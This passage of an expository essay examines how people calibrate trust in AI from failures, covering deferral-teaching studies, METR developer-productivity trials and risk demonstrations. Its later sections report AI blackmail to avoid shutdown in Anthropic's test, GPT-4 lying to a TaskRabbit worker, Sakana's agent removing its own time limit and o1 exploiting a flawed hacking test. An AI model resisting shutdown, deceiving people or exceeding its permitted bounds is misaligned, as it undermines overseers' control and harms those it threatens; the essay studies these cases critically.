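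That reversal is small. At the 99 percent threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The score at that threshold is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, so people were a little over 60 percent confident on those questions whichever model had answered. GPT-4's disadvantage was only a point or two, and each model's score came from just 500 pairs of questions. The results support the claim that seeing one answer teaches people little about where a model fails more strongly than the claim that stronger models are more misleading. All eight models are long out of date, but the calculus example would apply to any system whose abilities don't build on each other as a person's do.

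### Teaching with chosen examples

People might learn more from examples that someone has chosen and explained than from random answers. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with an AI that answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. To make its failures easy to learn, they simulated the AI so that it was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on the others.

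Their method assumes that people facing a new question think of similar examples they have seen, and fall back on their general opinion of the AI if none come to mind. An example is therefore useful if its lesson applies to many other questions and changes what people would otherwise have done. A computer program picked nine such examples. For each one, participants answered the question themselves, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They also saw typical words from similar questions and two more examples that marked roughly where the lesson stopped applying. They then wrote a rule in their own words.

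Of the 50 people taught this way, 25 wrote accurate rules about which topics the AI was good or bad at. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad (such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians), too narrow or about the wrong feature. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. Only 14 of 50 people in a comparison group wrote accurate rules after seeing examples chosen and explained by an older method.

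Participants then faced 15 new questions, of which the AI would get seven right and eight wrong. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. A third group had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding. The published scores make it possible to work out roughly how often each group handed over the two kinds of question:

| Group | Handed over when the AI was right | Handed over when the AI was wrong |
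|---|---|---|
| Taught, wrote accurate rules | 61% | 47% |
| Taught, wrote other rules | 63% | 55% |
| Not taught, saw the AI's answer | 61% | 39% |

Ideal users would have handed over all of the first kind and none of the second. Even people who had written accurate rules fell far short of this, although their rules were on screen beside each question. Mozannar and colleagues found that the taught group scored higher than the untaught group on questions they chose to answer themselves (68 against 58 out of 100) but lower on questions they handed over (51 against 58). Overall, the two groups were about equal.

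The comparison is a little unfair to the teaching, because people can often tell whether an answer is good once they see it. Even so, half of the participants didn't find a simple rule after nine carefully chosen examples, and those who did often failed to apply it. A real chatbot doesn't divide so neatly into topics where it is always right and topics where it is always wrong.

In a later project, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people written rules. They used one program to find groups of cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group in a sentence. During training, people tried an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description and the AI's success rate on such cases. At the end, they repeated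 any examples they had got wrong.

The training helped people look for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. With the AI's help, those who had the training were right 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.2 percent for those who didn't. The AI alone was right 79.0 percent of the time and people alone 78.5 percent. People who practiced with feedback but without the descriptions, using groups found by a different program, were right 80.4 percent of the time. That is not significantly better than no training, but it is also too close to 82.6 percent for us to be confident that the descriptions made the difference.

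The same approach did not improve accuracy in the experiment that used a chatbot's language model, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. They were right 74.4 percent of the time with the training and 75.0 percent without it. The researchers suggest that people had little to gain from overruling GPT-3.5 because it was already much more accurate than they were on their own, when they got 53 percent right. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation for each answer, and these explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty. In both experiments, even the untrained groups had read a summary of the AI's performance, so the results show only what the training added to that summary. The published results don't show whether people in either experiment relied less on wrong answers, more on right ones, or both.

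### Telling people where the system errs

People may find it easier to use a warning that appears when they need it than a lesson they have to remember. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) showed people a short description whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly, such as that the AI was 20 percent accurate on similar cases or usually confused two particular kinds of bird. The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. In each task, the AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one weak group and one of five in another. Participants worked without the AI, with the AI alone, or with the AI plus descriptions on the ten weak cases.

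On the reviews and the birds, people who had the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without the AI, while people who had the AI alone were not. But when the two groups with the AI were compared directly, their accuracy did not differ significantly on any task. With about 25 people in each group, only a large difference would have been significant. On the satellite images, people were already right about 90 percent of the time and had little room to improve.

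On the weak cases, the descriptions clearly helped with only one group, a pair of similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse at telling the two birds apart than people with no AI, and adding the description removed that disadvantage. For the other weak groups, the descriptions made no clear difference. This is surprising for the fake reviews, which had only two possible answers, so if the AI is right 20 percent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 percent of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think that people didn't know what to do with the information, which suggests that people need to be told how to respond as well as that the system may be wrong.

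On the strong cases, people with descriptions seemed to follow the AI more often than people who had the AI alone, though the difference was again not statistically clear. The researchers had not expected this. They suggest that when people know the errors fall into a few groups, the AI looks more dependable everywhere else. If so, a good description of failure would lower trust in the citations and raise it in the translations, as the user at the beginning of this section needed. The descriptions made no difference to participants' ratings of how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again, so a questionnaire about overall trust would have missed any effect they had.

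This approach works only if somebody knows where the system fails and the description appears next to the right cases. That was simple when the weak cases were reviews with more than three exclamation marks, but it is much harder for a chatbot that people can ask about anything. Descriptions also go out of date. A warning that chatbots can't count letters, for example, is no longer true of the best models. Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each update, which a company can do inside its own product but not for a video that people are still sharing.

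### Signs in the answer itself

Users can sometimes judge an answer without knowing the system's general pattern of failure. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a think-aloud study in which explanations, sources and inconsistencies shaped how much people relied on a language model's answers. A follow-up experiment tested how each affected reliance on right and wrong answers.

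Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Like a general loss of trust, this changed how much people relied on the model without making them more selective. People who had clickable sources were more selective, relying more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Noticing inconsistencies in the explanations could also reduce people's reliance on wrong answers, much as contradictions made people less likely to follow the invented chatbot Theta.

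A visible contradiction has one advantage over a famous failure. It is in the answer the user is about to rely on, so they don't have to work out whether a legal question is anything like counting letters. A demonstration could show people a contradiction or an unsupported citation in the kind of answer they normally ask for, and have them practise finding one. The Berlin trainees became more watchful only for the type of failure they had seen, so the practice would probably need to cover each type separately. It would not help with false answers that are consistent and have no sources to check. For those, users still need to know which tasks the system does badly.

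## How developers and experienced users read failures

Software developers who use AI see it fail frequently. The code it writes may crash, fail a test or draw a complaint from a colleague, so they often find out within minutes that it is wrong. Most people who use chatbots get no such feedback. If seeing many failures is enough to calibrate people's trust, developers should be among the best calibrated users of AI.

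In this section, "developers" means people who use AI systems to build other software, such as a programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug in a web page. The word can also mean the much smaller group who train and test the AI systems themselves, at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but nearly all the evidence is about the first group.

### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer worked on a large open-source project, and they had contributed to these projects for an average of five years.

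The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs they wanted to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, but after the trial they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent.

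The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95 percent confidence interval is 2 to 39 percent). But even if the true slowdown was 2 percent, the developers misjudged AI's effect by 22 percentage points. The setting was also unusual, because the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found signs that both factors contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against assuming that it applies to other kinds of programming.

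### Noticing errors without counting their cost

The developers noticed the AI's mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They were fairly wary of the code but still overestimated how much the tool helped them.

This is possible because the two judgements need different evidence. A developer can check whether code works by running it, but to tell whether AI saved time, they would need to know how long the same task would have taken without it. People rarely do the same task twice from scratch. Developers can therefore learn something about the tool from its failures without learning how well they are working with it.

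Suppose a developer spends 3 minutes writing a request to an AI, waiting for the answer and checking it. The answer is good 40 percent of the time, and a good answer saves 6 minutes of work. The average saving is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 minutes, so the developer loses 0.6 minutes per request. They might know the 40 percent figure and still believe that AI makes them faster, if the code they didn't have to write is easier to remember than the minutes they spent checking. In that case, seeing more failures at the same rate would not correct their belief.

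The developers in the trial could usually tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time they took. Practice with Cursor didn't clearly help, as the researchers saw no improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Some developers reported that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker.

The developers misjudged their own performance, and this affected how much they relied on AI. They didn't have to use it, but they did on about 84 percent of the tasks where it was allowed and the researchers checked the screen recordings. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism about AI among the likely causes of the slowdown. The people in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments also overestimated themselves, but this led them to rely on a machine too little.

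### What has changed since early 2025

The slowdown result is now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these results unreliable because many developers would no longer take part if they had to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some from joining.

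Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI was likely to help most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

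The same data weakly suggest that developers partly know where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall. A calibrated user needs this kind of specific knowledge, but the selection problems make the evidence for it shaky.

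Models have also kept improving. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026, people tried to speed up a program for training AI models. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot compared one model with another, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

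It is unclear whether developers still misjudge their own speed. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and researchers. The median respondent said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value gains can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an unnecessary dashboard.

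Some of these answers were clearly too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. But METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had measured both AI's effect on people's work and what they believed that effect to be. AI now saves many developers time, so they are probably right that it helps, but nobody has shown that they know how much.

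METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they know about the 2025 trial and have corrected their estimates. If so, evidence that other people misjudged their own speed may correct users' estimates in a way that seeing the AI's daily mistakes doesn't. But METR also says its staff may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI speeds up less.

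Developers judging how much time AI saves them can also overlook the extra work it creates for other people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) made people more productive at coding, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review new code and sent more of it back for changes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a similar pattern in data on 22,000 developers, where review times and bugs grew several times faster than individual gains. Developers who finish sooner but hand over flawed code may therefore be wrong to assume that their team is also faster.

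### Overestimating oneself with ChatGPT

The same kind of error appears outside programming. In October 2025, a team led by Aalto University in Finland published two experiments in which about 500 people solved logic problems from the American law school admission test. Half of them used ChatGPT, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. After each task, participants judged how well they had done, and the researchers offered extra money for accurate judgements.

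People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Normally, the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern vanished among the ChatGPT users, who overestimated themselves whatever their level. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident.

This result casts doubt on the idea that understanding AI will correct overtrust, but the researchers didn't assign people to different levels of AI literacy. If participants rated their own literacy, some may think highly of themselves in general, and so rate themselves highly at both understanding AI and solving logic problems. The result is good evidence that feeling knowledgeable about AI doesn't make people accurate, but weaker evidence that learning about AI makes them less accurate.

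Participants may also have been misjudging ChatGPT rather than themselves. Many just copied a question into ChatGPT and accepted its answer, and few sent more than one prompt per question. If all of someone's answers come from ChatGPT, overestimating their own score is the same as overestimating ChatGPT. In the METR trial, developers rejected most of what the AI wrote, so overtrust in its output can't easily explain their mistake.

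In either case, people wouldn't learn how well they had done on the logic problems, or whether they would have done better alone, by watching ChatGPT miscount the letters in a word.

### Less trust and more use

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who used AI rose while the share who trusted the accuracy of its output fell. The figures for use and general attitude come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and those for trust and distrust come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and Tech Brew (2025).

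| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% |
| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% |
| Trust their accuracy | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust their accuracy | 31% | 46% |

Almost everyone who answered the 2025 question about use also answered the one about trust. Since 79 percent used AI and 46 percent distrusted it, at least 25 percent must have done both (79 + 46 − 100). Inferring reliance from trust ratings would have given the wrong direction of change.

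Using a tool one distrusts can be sensible when its output is easy to check. The surveys didn't follow the same people from year to year, so they can't show whether developers saw more failures, became more realistic and learned to use AI where it works. Reluctant developers who took up AI in 2025, perhaps because their employers wanted them to, would have raised use without raising trust. Stack Overflow also added a neutral answer to the trust question, although that should have lowered distrust as well as trust.

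The most common complaint in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, chosen by 66 percent, was AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". These errors are nearly the opposite of the failures in viral clips. Absurdly wrong code often crashes, so the developer throws it away, but code that is almost right may pass a quick check and take an hour to repair later. A developer can therefore become very good at spotting ridiculous errors and still lose most of their time to plausible ones.

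Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the answer options had changed. The 87 percent includes the 48 percent who said they trust AI when they can easily verify what it produces. A developer could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and this answer in 2026 without changing their mind. The share with a favourable view of AI is easier to compare, and it rose only slightly, from 60 to 62 percent.

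The question about use changed too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose whether to take the survey, so they may not represent developers in general. Still, the new answers about trust are more informative than the old ones because they separate kinds of task. Only 7 percent said they trust AI for many tasks, including important decisions, while 12 percent said they don't trust it for most work.

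Developers report using AI in ways that fit this. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, but only 20 percent used it to release software or to run and repair live systems. Developers seem to rely on AI more where mistakes are easier to catch, as in familiar code, than where they do more harm, as in live systems. The survey didn't measure how reliable the AI was, so we can't tell from it whether developers rely on AI the right amount for each task.

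### Chatbot designers and model builders

These trials and surveys show how much people rely on AI, but not what they conclude from a particular failure. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), an early study that examined this more directly, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched people with no expertise in AI try to design a chatbot by writing instructions for a language model. The participants tried things haphazardly, generalised too much from what they saw, and expected the model to take instructions as a person would. Because they were beginners and the models have changed enormously since then, the study is weak evidence about professionals today.

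Experience may make odd failures less surprising. In an exploratory analysis of their diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues found that errors on easy diagrams may matter mainly to people who rarely follow AI.

Model builders are better equipped than anyone else to interpret a failure. When a clip of a mistake spreads, they can test the model on thousands of similar questions to measure how often it happens. They can also train the model to stop making the mistake, which may lead them to treat an odd failure as a bug to fix and pay less attention to what it implies about other tasks. The Go program KataGo illustrates the danger. After its developers trained it against the first successful attack, attackers found new ways to beat it. But we can't tell from what the developers did whether they expected the fix to hold.

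None of this research provides direct evidence of how model builders read odd failures. The closest evidence is a set of forecasts from METR's 2025 trial. Becker and colleagues asked 54 machine learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, to predict the result, and paid them more for better predictions. On average, they expected AI to cut the developers' time by 38 percent. Thirty-four economics experts expected 39 percent, so technical knowledge of AI was no advantage. The developers' own forecast of 24 percent was closer to the actual result, though still far off. However, the experts were predicting other people's work, and their average combines company researchers with academics.

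AI companies ask their own staff how much AI speeds them up, but outsiders can check little of what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Even people who build the models and can see their company's internal data apparently find it hard to tell how much the models help them.

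## Demonstrations used to warn about AI risk

Some people demonstrate AI failures to warn that future systems could escape human control, with results as bad as human extinction. They hope that seeing a present-day system misbehave will make this danger easier to believe. A demonstration can make the danger more believable and still leave people with a mistaken understanding of the system.

### Two different warnings

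Miscounting the letters in a word is evidence that an AI system is unreliable, but lying to users, sabotaging their work or threatening them is a warning that AI may act against the people who run it. Researchers call this second problem misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers or users don't want.

Showing people that AI is unreliable can make them take warnings about misalignment less seriously. Someone who watches a chatbot miscount the r's in "strawberry" may decide that it is too stupid to be dangerous, but letter counting reveals very little about skill at other tasks, such as breaking into computers. An error rate that is too high for legal citations, nearly all of which must be right, can still be low enough for an attack, because software can keep trying until it succeeds once. If an AI agent succeeds at only 10 percent of attempted break-ins, and each attempt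 is independent, it has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰).

An unreliable system can also do serious harm without a misaligned goal, for example by misreading a routine instruction and deleting the wrong files. Silly errors support the warning that developers can't fully predict what their systems will do, but they are much weaker evidence that a system would resist its developers.

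Demonstrations of misalignment can mislead people too. To blackmail someone, an AI has to find a secret, work out why it matters and write a convincing threat. A viewer who is alarmed by the motive might still be impressed by the competence, and then trust the same AI more with an ordinary job such as summarising a contract.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic described the best-known demonstration of misaligned behavior when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model controlled an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

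A fuller report from the same year, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, extended the test to 16 models from several companies. In the main version, the researchers instructed each model to promote American interests. The model then read in the emails that the company was changing direction and would replace it with a model that had the opposite goals. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 80 percent and Qwen3-235B 9 percent. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12 percent of runs after the researchers made a small addition to it. When the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict of goals, no model misbehaved.

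The researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind, and that his superiors were out of reach. Anthropic explains that this channelled any misconduct into a single behaviour, which made the models easier to compare. It also reports that models preferred ethical options when they had them, and that it knew of no such misconduct in real use at the time.

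A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the test was to have something to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team wanted "results that are visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment before.

Closing off the alternatives to blackmail makes sense in a laboratory, but someone who hears the result as a story may take "96 percent" as the chance that Claude would blackmail them. The figure applies only once a very unusual situation has arisen. Suppose AI agents handle 100 million office tasks a day. If one task in 10 million resembled the test, a model that blackmails in 96 percent of such cases would do so about ten times a day. If only one in 10 billion did, it would do so about once every three and a half months. The test doesn't measure how often such situations arise, so policymakers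 can't use it to judge which of these is closer to the truth.

### Chimpanzees, desserts and actors

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risk, sharply criticises such tests. It compares research on AI "scheming", or covertly pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Excitement about this research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs made by his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and his trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

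Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming also relies too much on striking anecdotes, which lose their context as people repeat them. In one famous story, GPT-4 lied to a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit by posing as a blind person. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, or that the researcher did the web browsing because the model couldn't.

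They also suspect that the cover story is much of what makes these tests seem menacing. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and then told it that another was better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would be frightened. Some shutdown tests have the same structure, with one instruction to finish a task and another to stop. The critics object that the blackmail test put the model under strong pressure and left it no other way to reach its goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often an AI would blackmail anyone in less contrived circumstances. They compare the model to an actor playing a gangster, whose violence on stage doesn't predict what the actor will do at home. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems, and they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

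This criticism is right about frequency, and Anthropic had already conceded part of it in its report. The comparison with an actor is less convincing. An actor's gun is a prop, whereas an AI agent with a real email account would send a real threat, whatever role it was playing. Actors also know when they are acting, and would behave worse in a performance than in real life. In a further experiment, Anthropic told Claude to assess whether it was in a test before acting, and Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test, although what it said may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

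### A machine with a human motive

The blackmail test shows nearly the opposite of a non-humanlike failure. Its scenario has a guilty secret, a deadline and an AI in the role of a threatened employee, so readers immediately understand why the AI resorts to blackmail. In *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, Nolan (2025) told Fortune readers that the scenario was fictional, but people who saw only the headline would probably have pictured a real engineer and a machine that was afraid to die.

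A story like the blackmail one may lower trust in AI while making AI seem more like a person. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the companion video led people to see more of a mind in language models but barely changed how often they followed a chatbot's answers. The blackmail story might likewise change what people think AI is without changing how they use it. But the companion in the video was friendly, and people may respond differently to an AI that blackmails someone.

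Anthropic has since attributed the behaviour mainly to training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). If so, the behaviour resembled fiction because the model was reproducing a common plot, and people who knew that plot from films could have predicted it.

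*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's follow-up work on the problem. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company also used stories to address it, writing new training data in which fictional AI characters face similar dilemmas, behave well and explain their reasons. By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the misalignment test.

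The blackmail test is therefore out of date, like the strawberry question. A speaker who tells an audience in late 2026 that Claude blackmails people is describing models from the first half of 2025. But training on similar dilemmas may have improved the models' conduct in the test more than their conduct elsewhere. The Go program KataGo similarly learned to handle one attack and then lost to variations on it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

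### Why experts are seldom surprised

Even a carefully designed demonstration may fail to persuade a knowledgeable viewer. An AI system's behaviour follows from its code, training and instructions, so someone who studies these afterwards can usually explain the result. An optimist can then call the behaviour obvious and see no reason to worry more than before. Some of this is hindsight, because many people who find a result obvious would not have predicted it. But someone who did expect the result has no reason to worry more because of it.

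Suppose that two people both think there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will be hard to control. One is an expert who would expect blackmail in Anthropic's scenario 90 percent of the time, whether or not AI is hard to control. The result should leave the expert's estimate at 10 percent. The other is a newcomer, who would expect blackmail 50 percent of the time if AI is hard to control and only 5 percent of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the newcomer's estimate rises to

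(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53.

People who use demonstrations can reply that they are meant for newcomers. An expert who learns nothing from the blackmail test might still be too optimistic for another reason, such as expecting companies to notice dangerous behaviour and stop in time. A test of a model's behaviour can't show whether companies will do that.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the presenter responsible for what the newcomer knows. The newcomer's figure of 5 percent came from not knowing how the researchers built the test. If they learned that the scenario left the model no other way to reach its goal, they might raise that figure to 40 percent, and their estimate would then rise only to 0.05 / 0.41, or about 12 percent. In this example, nearly all of the jump from 10 to 53 percent came from not knowing the set-up. A presenter who leaves out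 the set-up will therefore alarm people more than the test justifies.

### How alarming signs become ordinary bugs

Knowing why an AI did something alarming can also make people dismiss too much. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses this in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), which starts with two incidents. In one, an experimental "AI scientist" from the Japanese startup Sakana removed a time limit that its makers had set. The program's job included fixing any error it met, and running out of time counted as an error, though the incident sounded like a machine breaking free. In the other, OpenAI's model o1, code-named Strawberry, took a hacking test that the testers had set up badly and reached the target file by a route they hadn't intended.

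Alexander recalls that people in 2010 would have considered an AI dangerous if it lied to users, did things its makers never wanted, or tried to get out of its test environment. By 2024 AIs had done all of this in some form, and each time the explanation was dull. He sees the same pattern in arguments about intelligence. Chess seemed a good test of intelligence until the computer Deep Blue beat the human champion in 1997, and then people decided that Deep Blue was only searching through moves. He imagines a future in which everybody knows that AIs sometimes try to escape and nobody finds it scary, because it has become a routine cybersecurity problem.

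He doesn't say these dismissals are always wrong. Some people who talked to ELIZA in the 1960s refused to conclude that computers could now think, and they were right.

A dull explanation should reassure people only if it gives a reason to expect the behaviour to stop. A worn brake pad may completely explain a crash, but every other car with the same pad is still dangerous. The explanation for Sakana's program is fairly reassuring because it points to one tool that treated every error as something to fix. The explanation for o1 is less reassuring. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but it also saw elements of power seeking because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. An agent trained to finish its tasks might well do the same on other tasks.

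### Whether odd behaviour shows an alien mind

Some people see AI's strangeness as a warning in itself. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't choose what the systems will want. On this argument, strange behaviour that nobody trained for is evidence of an alien mind behind the human-sounding text, and a far more powerful mind of that kind would have its own goals and no particular reason to keep people alive.

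If they are right, a single odd failure could both correct anthropomorphism and warn of danger. But an odd failure is mainly evidence that a system's abilities are organised differently from a person's, not that its goals are different. A pocket calculator works very differently from a person and has no goals at all. Letter counting goes wrong partly because of how text reaches the model, which has little to do with what the model would pursue if it could. To support the argument, an odd failure has to involve the system's aims. A system that kept pursuing something its developers had tried to train out of it would be much better evidence than one that couldn't spell.

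Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised a common objection with Soares at a public event in March 2026. Language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals and values. The objection is more convincing about models' understanding than about their motives, since con artists also understand what people want. In the blackmail test, the threat worked because the model understood human embarrassment. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the model learned the bad behaviour from human writing too. That explanation also gives some hope, because better-chosen stories seem to have changed the behaviour, at least in the test.

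### What an audience took from one talk

The Harvard event also produced some evidence on who changes their mind. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event, in which Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

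Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, but the change depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject. One person had heard nothing at all, and the others divided as follows:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
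| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is what we would expect if people respond to what surprises them. The groups started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry doesn't explain why the experts' estimates stayed about the same. But there were only ten experts, and the two who lowered their estimates could easily have done so by chance. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity after the event, when those who had just changed their minds may have decided they hadn't known much before.

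The audience was far from typical. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The researchers had no comparison group and did not check whether the change lasted. The event also consisted of arguments, so the results do not show how newcomers respond to seeing an AI misbehave.

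Newcomers became more confident as well as more worried, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people who raised their estimates also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people were updating their beliefs. That may be so, but an hour with one speaker can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and their estimates can't be checked because nobody knows the correct answer.

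### Concrete harms and vivid stories

Campaigners usually want people to act, which requires more than belief. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction are a poor way to prompt action, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

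In one study, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

This method ranks messages well but can't measure how much effect each one has. Even if every message made people more likely to sign a petition, one would still rank last. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower the theme's average a lot. The average for mental health, for example, fell sharply because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. A message can also be compelling without being accurate, so the results are a guide to mobilising people, not to informing them.

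Randomised experiments have found similar results. The Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest and campaigning, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On a scale where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14. However, in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction warnings raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

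The vividness of a warning affects how much concern it raises, as does its subject. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI harm, such as a deepfake or a biased facial recognition system. Some stories followed one victim and others gave statistics about the same problem. Every kind of story raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more. This supports Anthropic's hunch that policymakers would remember something visceral. It also means that concern can rise for reasons unrelated to how common a harm is, since statistics about the wider problem had less effect.

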